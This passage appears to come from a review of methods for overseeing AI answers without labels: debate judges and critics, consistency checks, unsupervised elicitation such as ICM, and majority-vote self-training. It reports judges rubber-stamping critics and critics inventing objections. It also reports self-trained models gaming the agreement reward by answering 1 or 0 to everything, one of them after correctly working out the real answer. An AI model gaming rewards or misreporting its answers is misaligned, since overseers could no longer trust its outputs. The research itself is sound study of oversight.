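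A judge can also reject a critique that identifies a real bug. In another problem, a program printed 4 for an input of 0 when the right answer was 1. The critic identified that input, though it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge claimed in a table that the code handled 0 as a special case. The code had no such line, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

Claude Opus reviewed transcripts that ended in a correct verdict to measure how often judges did some checking of their own. In the three pairs that benefited, judges did so in at least 91% of these cases when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases in consultancy but only 31% in full debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked these reviews, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

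The two conditions are plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish them. Both conditions held in the three pairs that benefited and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show which one matters more. The successful pairs also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain the entire benefit.

A rerun with a better judge somewhat supports the condition about the critic's advantage. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as judge of the same programming debates, macro-F1 with the solution alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while the score after a debate hardly changed. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3. An overseer who can run and trust a stronger judge may therefore get most of the benefit without a critic.

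The judge's prompt also affected the results. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example independently, which led it to invent bugs in correct programs in some debates. A simpler prompt raised the 35B judge's score in consultancy and cut debate's lead to 7 points. This smaller lead is the better estimate of the critic's value for this pair. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge began to return verdicts in the wrong format.

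An earlier study by two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, used smaller models and found debate worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In one programming condition, where two debaters each wrote a program, the judge approved 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the programs.

The later paper blames faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the benchmark. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates but the test required nine, so a judge who approved a reasonable program would be marked wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because debate with one proposer also did worse than consultancy on grid puzzles, 72.6% to 78.0%, before the researchers began selecting the best of four speeches. The weaker models may account for the rest.

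### Checking the critic or copying it

A judge can score well by copying a good critic, and several results suggest this happened. For the larger Qwen pair, judge recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564, and the smallest Qwen judge's from 0.775 to 0.522. Elasky and colleagues don't define recall here, so the drops are more informative than the values. They conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping", although it was instructed to verify the solution itself.

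This seems to conflict with the finding that the larger pair's judge did its own checking in 98% of cases. But that figure comes from a review of transcripts with correct verdicts only, so it is little evidence of how the judge behaves when the critic misleads it. A judge can also work through an example and still adopt the critic's mistake.

The drop could be due to problem difficulty as well as deference, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would also do worse alone. Comparing the judge's verdicts on those problems with and without the critique would separate the two explanations.

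The overall scores suggest that the judge contributed little. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen critic misjudged 10.7% of solutions, while the judge misjudged 12.1% after the full debate. An overseer could have used the critic's opinion as the verdict.

That would be reasonable if the overseer trusted the critic. If the overseer uses the judge because it doesn't trust the stronger model, the main thing to measure is how well the judge resists bad critiques. The critics in these experiments mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, but on programming problems they also made up objections to correct ones. One critic misread a program by leaving out a line that updated a counter, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out.

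The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pair, so they may share blind spots. The researchers expect a critic from another family to raise different objections but haven't yet reported a test of this.

### Two objections to the experiment

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments questioned the use of macro-F1. Judges approve more answers in consultancy than in debate, and macro-F1 is higher for a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split. For example, if half the answers are correct, a judge that approves half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that approves 90% at random has about 0.40, even though both are right half the time.

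Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and recalculated. On programs, the larger Qwen judge approved 79% of solutions in debate and 86% in consultancy. Random judges with these approval rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the bias accounts for only about one of the 14 points. Balanced accuracy, which a random judge can't raise by changing its approval rate, rose by 14.3 points for this pair, 14.0 for Gemini and 13.1 for Claude.

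The objection has more force in mathematics. There, debate raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 by 15.5 points over consultancy, but raised its balanced accuracy by only 6.3 points and its ordinary accuracy by 2.5. When a judge approves nearly everything, a few correct rejections can raise macro-F1 sharply. The improvement is still statistically significant, but it is less than half as large in balanced accuracy as in macro-F1.

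The same researcher objected that a critic who may agree isn't an adversary, and that the arrangement is really a grader with extra steps. The authors agree that it isn't adversarial. They chose it because forcing a model to attack answers it believes are correct would make the comparison unrealistic, and they hope to train models under both sets of rules. Their results are therefore good evidence about a critic that tries to be accurate, but an overseer worried about one that tries to get a wrong answer accepted still needs the adversarial experiments.

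### Testing a critic before adopting it

The researchers recommend a trial on a small set of problems with known answers, taken from the kind of work the judge will actually grade. With some additions for measuring deference, it could run as follows:

1. Collect solutions from the model that the judge will oversee, including plenty of wrong ones, and check that the answer key is right.
2. Have the judge grade each solution alone. Record its true and false positive rates.
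3. Have the critic grade the same solutions. If its balanced accuracy is no better than the judge's, look for another critic.
4. Have the judge grade them again with the critique, in a fresh call that doesn't show its earlier verdict. Compare the results with step 2 and not with consultancy.
5. Separate the problems where the critic was right from those where it was wrong. In each group, count how many of the judge's verdicts the critique corrected and how many it spoiled.
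6. Attach some deliberately false critiques to correct solutions, and some unjustified endorsements to wrong ones. Read the judge's reasoning to see whether it tests the claims.

The separate verdict in step 2 may be worth keeping in regular use. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that training usually produced better models when the judge gave its verdict before writing a critique. One explanation it offers is that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weaker judge. Those judges wrote their own critiques, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effect of another model's critique.

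A small trial will detect only large effects. With 120 puzzles, the estimated gain of 14 points for Gemini had a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 23. The trial also needs enough cases where the critic is wrong, which are rare if the critic is good. The planted critiques in step 6 supply more. If the judge accepts most of the false critiques, the overseer should treat the judge's verdict as the critic's opinion and not as a second check.

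## Testing a model's answers for contradictions

An overseer can sometimes show that a model is wrong by asking it related questions and checking whether its answers contradict each other. Unlike a critic, the overseer doesn't have to find the flaw in a particular answer.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for contradictions in the answers of systems that outperform people at their task. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through, so at least one forecast is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

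### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that a bill will become law this year and 0.55 that it won't. If the model will bet at these odds, it will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the bill becomes law and 0.55 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. A bettor sells it both tickets for 1.15. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor keeps 0.15 whether or not the bill becomes law.

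Decision theorists call a set of bets that loses in every possible outcome a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities exactly when some probability distribution fits all of them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this theorem to test AI systems without labels. The measure is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake:

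$$L(p) = \max_{b}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i\,(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p_i), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $E_i$, $b_i$ is the bettor's stake on it (negative when the bettor sells), and $\omega$ runs over the possible outcomes. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the bill, the best stakes are −0.5 on each event, which guarantee the bettor 0.075. This is half the earlier figure because the total stake is now one unit instead of two.

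A second model gives the same bill a 0.90 probability of passing and a 0.10 probability of failing. These add up to 1, so no Dutch book exists and $L$ is 0. But the bill may have no sponsor and almost no chance of passing. Forecasters measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If the bill fails, the second model scores 0.81 and the first about 0.28, so the first is much more accurate even though it contradicted itself.

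A valid check never rejects a set of correct answers, so its true positive rate on whole sets is 1. Its false positive rate depends on how often wrong answers happen to be consistent with each other, which the check can't measure.

### Building the checks

Fluri and colleagues put together 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants, for four kinds of check. They took most of the questions from an existing dataset and wrote or generated the rest. They scored each violation from 0 to 1, and the last two columns of the table show the share of cases that scored above 0.2.

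| Check | Example | Requirement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will women hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035? Will they hold half or fewer? | The probabilities add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | One question about banana exports, worded in different ways | The probabilities are equal | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The men's 100 m record in five future years | The record time never rises | 42.0% | 16.0% |
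| Conditional probability | Events A and B, each alone and each given the other | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved least on conditional probability, but its scores on that check are not comparable with those on the negation check. The conditional score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the threshold of 0.2. To reach the same threshold on the negation check, the probabilities of an event and its negation have to add up to 0.2 more or less than 1.

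When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases.

The related questions must be related in the way the check assumes. A careless paraphrase can change a deadline, and the model would then be right to change its forecast. The questions should also go to the model separately, because a model that sees them together can make its answers match. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer the two together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The instruction improved the score on one check without making the forecasts more consistent in general.

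The same approach works where nobody can grade individual answers. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person, but even a beginner knows that rotating a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues compared Leela's evaluations of 200,000 such positions with those of rotated and mirrored copies. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.5 for only 0.09% of positions. In one position from a real game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black no chance after that move was played.

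Such failures are so rare that random testing can miss many of them. With a stronger setting of Leela, random positions produced a difference above 0.5 in 0.05% of cases. An algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions raised the rate to between 0.2% and 0.5%. An overseer who expects rare but serious mistakes should therefore search for contradictions instead of relying on a random sample.

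Even when a decision has no agreed right answer, the overseer can check whether the model's decisions are consistent with each other. For example, a worse criminal record should not help a suspect get bail. Researchers had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decide again with their criminal records changed. In 78 cases, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

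### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistency checks predict accuracy. They ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight models and compared the results with Brier scores on questions with known outcomes. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a simulated market that penalizes errors near 0 or 1 more heavily. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 miss that total by 0.10, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the first pair scores 0.010, their threshold for a failure, and the second scores 0.057.

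The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with a worse Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
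| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for some of this. The models' error rates on a college-level exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, and the combined checks did only slightly better. The conditional checks look more useful because they did well on both sets of questions, although there were few forecasters.

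One likely reason is that the conditional checks are harder to pass without thinking. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrase. It fails both conditional checks because the probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions of a chosen kind. This made the forecasts more consistent on the check for that kind, but it did not reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

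Newer models still contradict themselves, though not on every check. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two checks that compared the possible outcomes of a single event. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) put related questions separately to GPT-5.1, which could search the news, and still found contradictions. They then tried several ways to remove the contradictions. Using an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts eliminated every measured violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Adjusting the forecasts mathematically to make them consistent also eliminated every violation, and improved the score by 2.8%. Combining ten runs of the forecaster left many of the contradictions but improved the score by 6.6%.

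The best method was a small model trained to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. It removed more than 80% of the violations and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. The model was also trained on the real outcomes of past questions, so the gain doesn't show how much consistency alone would help. An overseer should treat a contradiction as a reason to re-examine the evidence behind both forecasts, because adjusting the numbers just to make them agree can make the more accurate forecast worse.

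### Using consistency to choose the labels

Some researchers go further and use consistency to decide which answers are true. Burns and colleagues introduced an early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in 2022. It takes each claim in two versions, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", and records the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads each version. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a score, to give the two versions confident, opposite scores.

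Truth reverses when "yes" becomes "no", but other features can too. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that a probe that looks for truth this way may instead detect whether a character mentioned in the prompt agrees with the claim. Even if the probe has found truth, an overseer can't tell from it which direction means true.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that fit together in the model's own judgment. It scores a labelled dataset $D$ as follows:

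$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) \;-\; I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from its example $x_i$ and all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same arithmetic problem are both labelled correct. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

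The claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests" can each be paired with their reverse. Logic requires one claim in each pair to be true and the other false, which leaves four possible labellings. Given the label "true" on the honesty claim, the model assigns a higher probability to the claim about correct code being true, so labelling both true gets a high score.

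Trying every labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the other labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives for the conflicting pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the new labels if the total score rises. If it falls, keep them only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
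5. Repeat, returning to earlier examples as well as new ones.

The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on different labels, with CCS for comparison. The comparison favors CCS, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best layer of the network and the direction that means true.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Crowdworkers' labels | CCS |
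|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is a man | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

These results are impressive for a method that uses no labels. On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so their labels would have limited the model. The win over crowdworkers on the third task is less striking, because each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four.

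Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant, using a reward model that had learned from ICM labels. Overall, this assistant did about as well as one whose reward model had learned from Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. But with 5,000 examples, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM labels. On two difficult test sets it reached 66%, while most of the other reward models were close to chance.

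ICM can find only a concept that the model already connects with the question. To demonstrate this, the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun. They made pairs in which only one poem used the word and asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model does not connect mentioning the sun with being a good poem. An overseer with unusual standards should expect ICM to miss them too.

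In a further experiment, models prompted with ICM's labelled examples did better than models prompted with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, many of the remaining errors come from the model's own misconceptions, and more searching for coherence would not remove them.

### Three harder tests

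Many benchmarks are easy for these methods because truth is the most obvious pattern in the data, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They used bootstrapped prompting, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels as a guide, instead of ICM. They chose it because earlier work had found it about as accurate as ICM while using much less compute.

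The first test added a feature more noticeable than truth. Each mathematics problem had one right and one wrong solution, and a professor mentioned in the prompt favoured one of them at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. In a similar test, with prompts about whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

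The second test trained the methods on unbalanced data, sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, and then had them tell safe sequences from malicious ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is guessing. Imbalance didn't always hurt performance. In mathematics, CCS did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, but clearly worse when every solution was right. An overseer looking for rare failures will usually have data like the all-right set.

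The third test mixed mathematics questions with political value judgments that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. The test measured the share of the overall spread in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50% means the method was equally confident on both kinds of question. The share was below 60% for every method.

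| Method | Political statements | Malicious commands (AUROC) | Mathematics mixed with politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Followed political leaning | At most 0.75 | Separated mathematics from politics |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Followed political leaning | At most 0.75 | Good at mathematics, overconfident on politics |
| Probe trained on easy labelled questions | Followed political leaning | 0.87 with a large model, 0.67 with a small one | Confidence measure below 60% |
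| Ensembles of PCA probes | Followed factual correctness more closely | At most 0.75 | Weaker at mathematics in at least one version |

The last row shows the remedy the researchers tried. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations for "yes" and "no" differ most. An ensemble combines the scores from 128 or 256 of these directions, in the hope that at least some of them track the truth. The ensemble recovered the right concept on the political statements, where every other method failed, but it didn't solve the other two problems. The probe trained on easy questions did best on the commands because the imbalance didn't affect its training data, which were simple comparisons of numbers.

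Results in real use could be worse than these figures suggest. The researchers used the correct answers to decide which direction meant "true" for the fully unsupervised probes. An overseer without the answers couldn't do that, and would also see no sign that a method had sorted statements by politics instead of truth.

### The theoretical case for coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a pretrained model, called the prior:

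$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

A set of answers with a coherence of −10 would take 10 bits to write down in a code based on that model. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the answers with the shortest description. Statisticians have long preferred short descriptions to avoid fitting noise.

In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody else has it on either. 35% have mustard on burgers and 35% have ketchup on fries, and half of each group is also in the other. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.30 and a coherence of −1.74. Mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a probability of 0.175 and a coherence of −2.51, so the mayonnaise pair scores higher.

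In the same example, answering "mayonnaise" for both foods is more likely to be right about both for a random person, but it gets only 30% of the individual answers right on average, compared with 35% for "mustard" and "ketchup". An overseer who scores each answer separately would therefore do better with the less coherent pair.

The main theorem covers a learner that has some correct labels and uses coherence to choose among the answers that fit them. It shows that the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers maximises a lower bound on the learner's worst-case accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available. They acknowledge that a better lower bound doesn't guarantee better results in practice, and they haven't compared coherence with rival methods. For coherence with no explicit labels, they offer only a conjecture, supported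 by an informal argument.

They also answer the objection that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent. They reply that coherence is measured against everything the pretrained model has learned, so a story that conflicts with that knowledge gets a low score. This is a good reply about conspiracy theories, but it doesn't cover the failures that Canavan and colleagues found. Labelling statements by political leaning doesn't have to conflict with anything the model knows. The model can predict that pattern well too, and coherence gives no reason to prefer truth to it.

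The theory and the stress tests are therefore compatible. Coherence helps when the model already favours the right concept for the task, which it doesn't for the sun poems and political statements. An overseer can't use the theorem to find out which case they are in, because measuring how close the prior is to the correct answers requires some correct answers.

Past a certain point, making a model's answers more coherent can also make them less accurate. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school mathematics problems so that they fitted together better. In their best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but accuracy in each run's best round, typically around the twentieth, averaged 45.9%. Picking the best round afterwards exaggerates what early stopping could achieve, since some of those peaks are luck. They recommend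 stopping when accuracy starts to fall, but an overseer can detect that only with a sample of problems whose answers are known.

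## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

Consistency checks compare a model's answers to related questions. A simpler method is to ask one question many times and count how often the answers agree. Developers can train a model to raise that count, and this consensus reward requires no answer key. It often works well at first, because a model's most common answer tends to be right more often than one picked at random. But the reward is also high when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

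### The procedure

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe the training loop:

1. Take a batch of questions and sample many answers to each from the model, typically 32.
2. Find the most common final answer to each question. This stands in for the key.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample with that final answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model so that the rewarded samples become more likely.
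5. Repeat with the updated model, whose new answers produce new votes.

Zuo and colleagues developed much the same method at about the same time and called it test-time reinforcement learning. Voting requires a program to tell whether final answers match, so most of the experiments use mathematics.

In the first section's terms, the vote is a judge that is either perfect or harmful on any one question. If the most common answer is right, the vote approves every correct sample and no wrong ones. If that answer is wrong, the vote approves the wrong samples that match it and no correct ones, so the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is negative and training favours wrong answers.

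### A toy update

A simple update multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{r(b)}}$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the others, so the majority answer's probability is multiplied by $e$, about 2.72. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 20%.

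| | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| After one step | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| After two steps | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| After three steps | 94% | 4% | 2% |

On a second question, the right answer starts at 45% and a wrong one at 35%. The right answer then rises to 69%, 86% and 94% by the same arithmetic.

An overseer who tracked only the average accuracy on these two questions would see it rise from 40% to 49% in three steps, even though the model almost stopped giving the right answer to the first question. The average can never pass 50%, because the right answer was the model's most common answer at the start on only one of the two questions.

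He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence generally sharpen the preferences the model started with, which helps if the model is usually right when it is confident. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method of this kind. The timing of the fall depended more on the model's prior knowledge than on engineering choices.

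### From early gains to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. With each set, the model's best accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. With two of the sets, it matched the best accuracy of a model trained on the real answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 difficult problems called DAPO, it did about as well as the model trained on real answers for 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the other model kept improving.

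The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent words and the final answer 1. If all 32 samples end in 1, they all earn the full reward for agreement, so no other behaviour can score higher. On hard problems, always answering 1 may also be easier to learn than the mathematics.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-3B, on science questions with a majority-vote reward. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength. In its reasoning, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. By step 846 it was answering 0 to every question and earning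 the full reward because all its samples agreed. At least on these two questions, the model could still do the science, and training had changed only the answer it reported.

Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only the mathematics-specialised models they tested. One Llama model became less accurate at mathematics as its reward rose, although a related Llama model improved under the same reward after it was first trained on worked-out reasoning. An overseer should therefore not assume that a success with one family of models will carry over to another.

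Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse:

- Stopping early worked well, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. They found the peak with 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170 questions with known answers.
- Taking all the votes from the original model before training also kept training stable, and the final accuracy was similar.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented a collapse for three passes through the data. Selecting the problems on which the original model agreed with itself most worked too, and that requires no key.

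### Losses that the average hides

A model can become less accurate on many questions without any visible collapse. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each question through training, using three small models and two mathematics benchmarks. Among questions the models could solve at first, training made them more reliable on some (44.5% of all questions) and less accurate on others (21.6%). Only 0.7% of all questions went from unsolved to solved.

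The damage was worst in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B. It lost accuracy on 53.8% of the 500 problems in a benchmark, yet its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because, as in the toy case, gains on some problems outweighed losses on others.

The 0.7% figure does understate the method's benefit, since it leaves out questions that a model went from solving sometimes to solving nearly always. Qwen3-4B improved from 52.9% to 89.1% on the same 500 problems, although only 0.4% of them counted as newly learned. Only 0.8% got worse. For many purposes, it is useful to have a model reliably answer questions it used to get right half the time.

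### Why wrong votes can still give the right direction

The toy case updates each question separately, but a real model answers every question with the same network. Zuo and colleagues found that after a model trained on its own votes, its average accuracy was higher than the accuracy of its majority vote had been at the start. The toy case can't explain this, so training on some questions must have helped with others.

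Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. Each question's rewards produce a gradient, a direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. Training adds up the gradients for a whole batch, 256 questions in their main experiment, and makes one adjustment. They calculate that in batches of ordinary size, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output on its own question. The effect of wrong labels depends instead on whether those in a batch all push the network the same way.

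Suppose each of 400 questions contributes a push of 1 in a shared, useful direction. A hundred of them have wrong labels, and each wrong label adds a push of 10 in its own unrelated direction. The useful pushes total 400. The unrelated pushes mostly cancel, and their sum has a typical length of 10 × √100, or 100. If the wrong labels all pushed in the same direction, their total would be 1,000, more than twice the useful total. A batch ten times as large would cut the unrelated errors from 25% of the useful total to 8%, but errors in a shared direction would stay at 250%.

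Wilson and colleagues derive the general rule:

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

$R$ is the size of the sideways error relative to the update that true labels would give. $B$ is the number of questions in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the share whose majority answer is wrong. $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one question's error and its true-label gradient. $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors align with one another across questions, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the true-label gradients. If $\rho_e$ is 0, a large enough batch makes $R$ negligible however many votes are wrong, but if $\rho_e$ is positive, $R$ levels off above zero as the batch grows.

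They then measured the gradients of five models from two families. A cosine of 1 means two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. For all five models, the estimated cosine between the majority-vote update and the true-label update was 1 within the margin of error. The table gives further results for one of the models, with every reward applied to the same answers. The length rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right.

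| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, some reversed by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, more reversed by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |

(An estimate can come out slightly above 1 through sampling error.)

This is strong evidence that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Training on votes also corrected answers to problems outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

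But training with votes and training with true labels led to different results, even though they pointed the same way at each step. On the full test set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. The training runs used one model and covered only 20 steps. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues checked, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

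The near-perfect cosines in the gradient comparison also exclude the questions on which a consensus reward is at its worst, those where all 16 sampled answers were wrong. True labels give no signal on these questions because no sample is better than another, but a majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer.

The argument is compatible with the failures described above. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when training repeats the same questions, and Lin and colleagues trained on fixed sets of at most a few hundred questions. A collapse to one answer is an extreme case of shared error. Once a model starts answering 1 to many unrelated problems, the wrong votes all push it further towards that answer.

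The two groups disagree about taking the votes from the original model. Wilson and colleagues found that these labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered far less of the useful update. Shafayat and colleagues got similar final accuracy from them and more stable training. The stored votes look safer for a long run because they can't drift towards a single answer.

### Predicting which answer will win

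When two answers start close together, the first few votes can decide between them. In the toy case, if the first sample happened to favour the right answer, that answer would lead by 59% to 28% after a single step.

In November 2026, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, showed how to calculate the chance of such an upset before training starts. In the simplest case, where each answer's score can change separately, it is

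$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) = P\!\left(Y > \frac{\text{gap}}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

$Y$ is a standard normal variable. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's probability to the runner-up's, $\eta$ is the size of each training step, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the luck that accumulates in the votes. In the toy case, the gap is ln(45/35), or 0.25. If $\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$ were also 0.25, the runner-up would win about 16% of the time. If the gap were twice as large, it would win about 2% of the time.

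In a network, lowering the probability of a third answer can also lower the probability of one of the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues correct for this by calculating a shift from the untrained network and adding it to the gap. Without this correction, the formula predicted real training badly.

They tested the method on three models, with 500 ten-option questions for each. Their main predictions came from simulations run and stored before training. In the main tests, these predictions of whether the leading answer would win were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, with Brier scores 0.057 to 0.084 lower. In runs that continued for 300 steps, one option reached a probability of 95% on 1,792 questions, and no other option ever overtook it.

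The method predicts which answer will win, but not whether that answer is right. An overseer could use it to find questions whose outcome is still open and have experts answer those first. However, a question will look settled if a wrong answer has a large lead. The experiments covered only single-letter answers, so the method is untested on long reasoning and free-form answers.

### Warning signs that need no key

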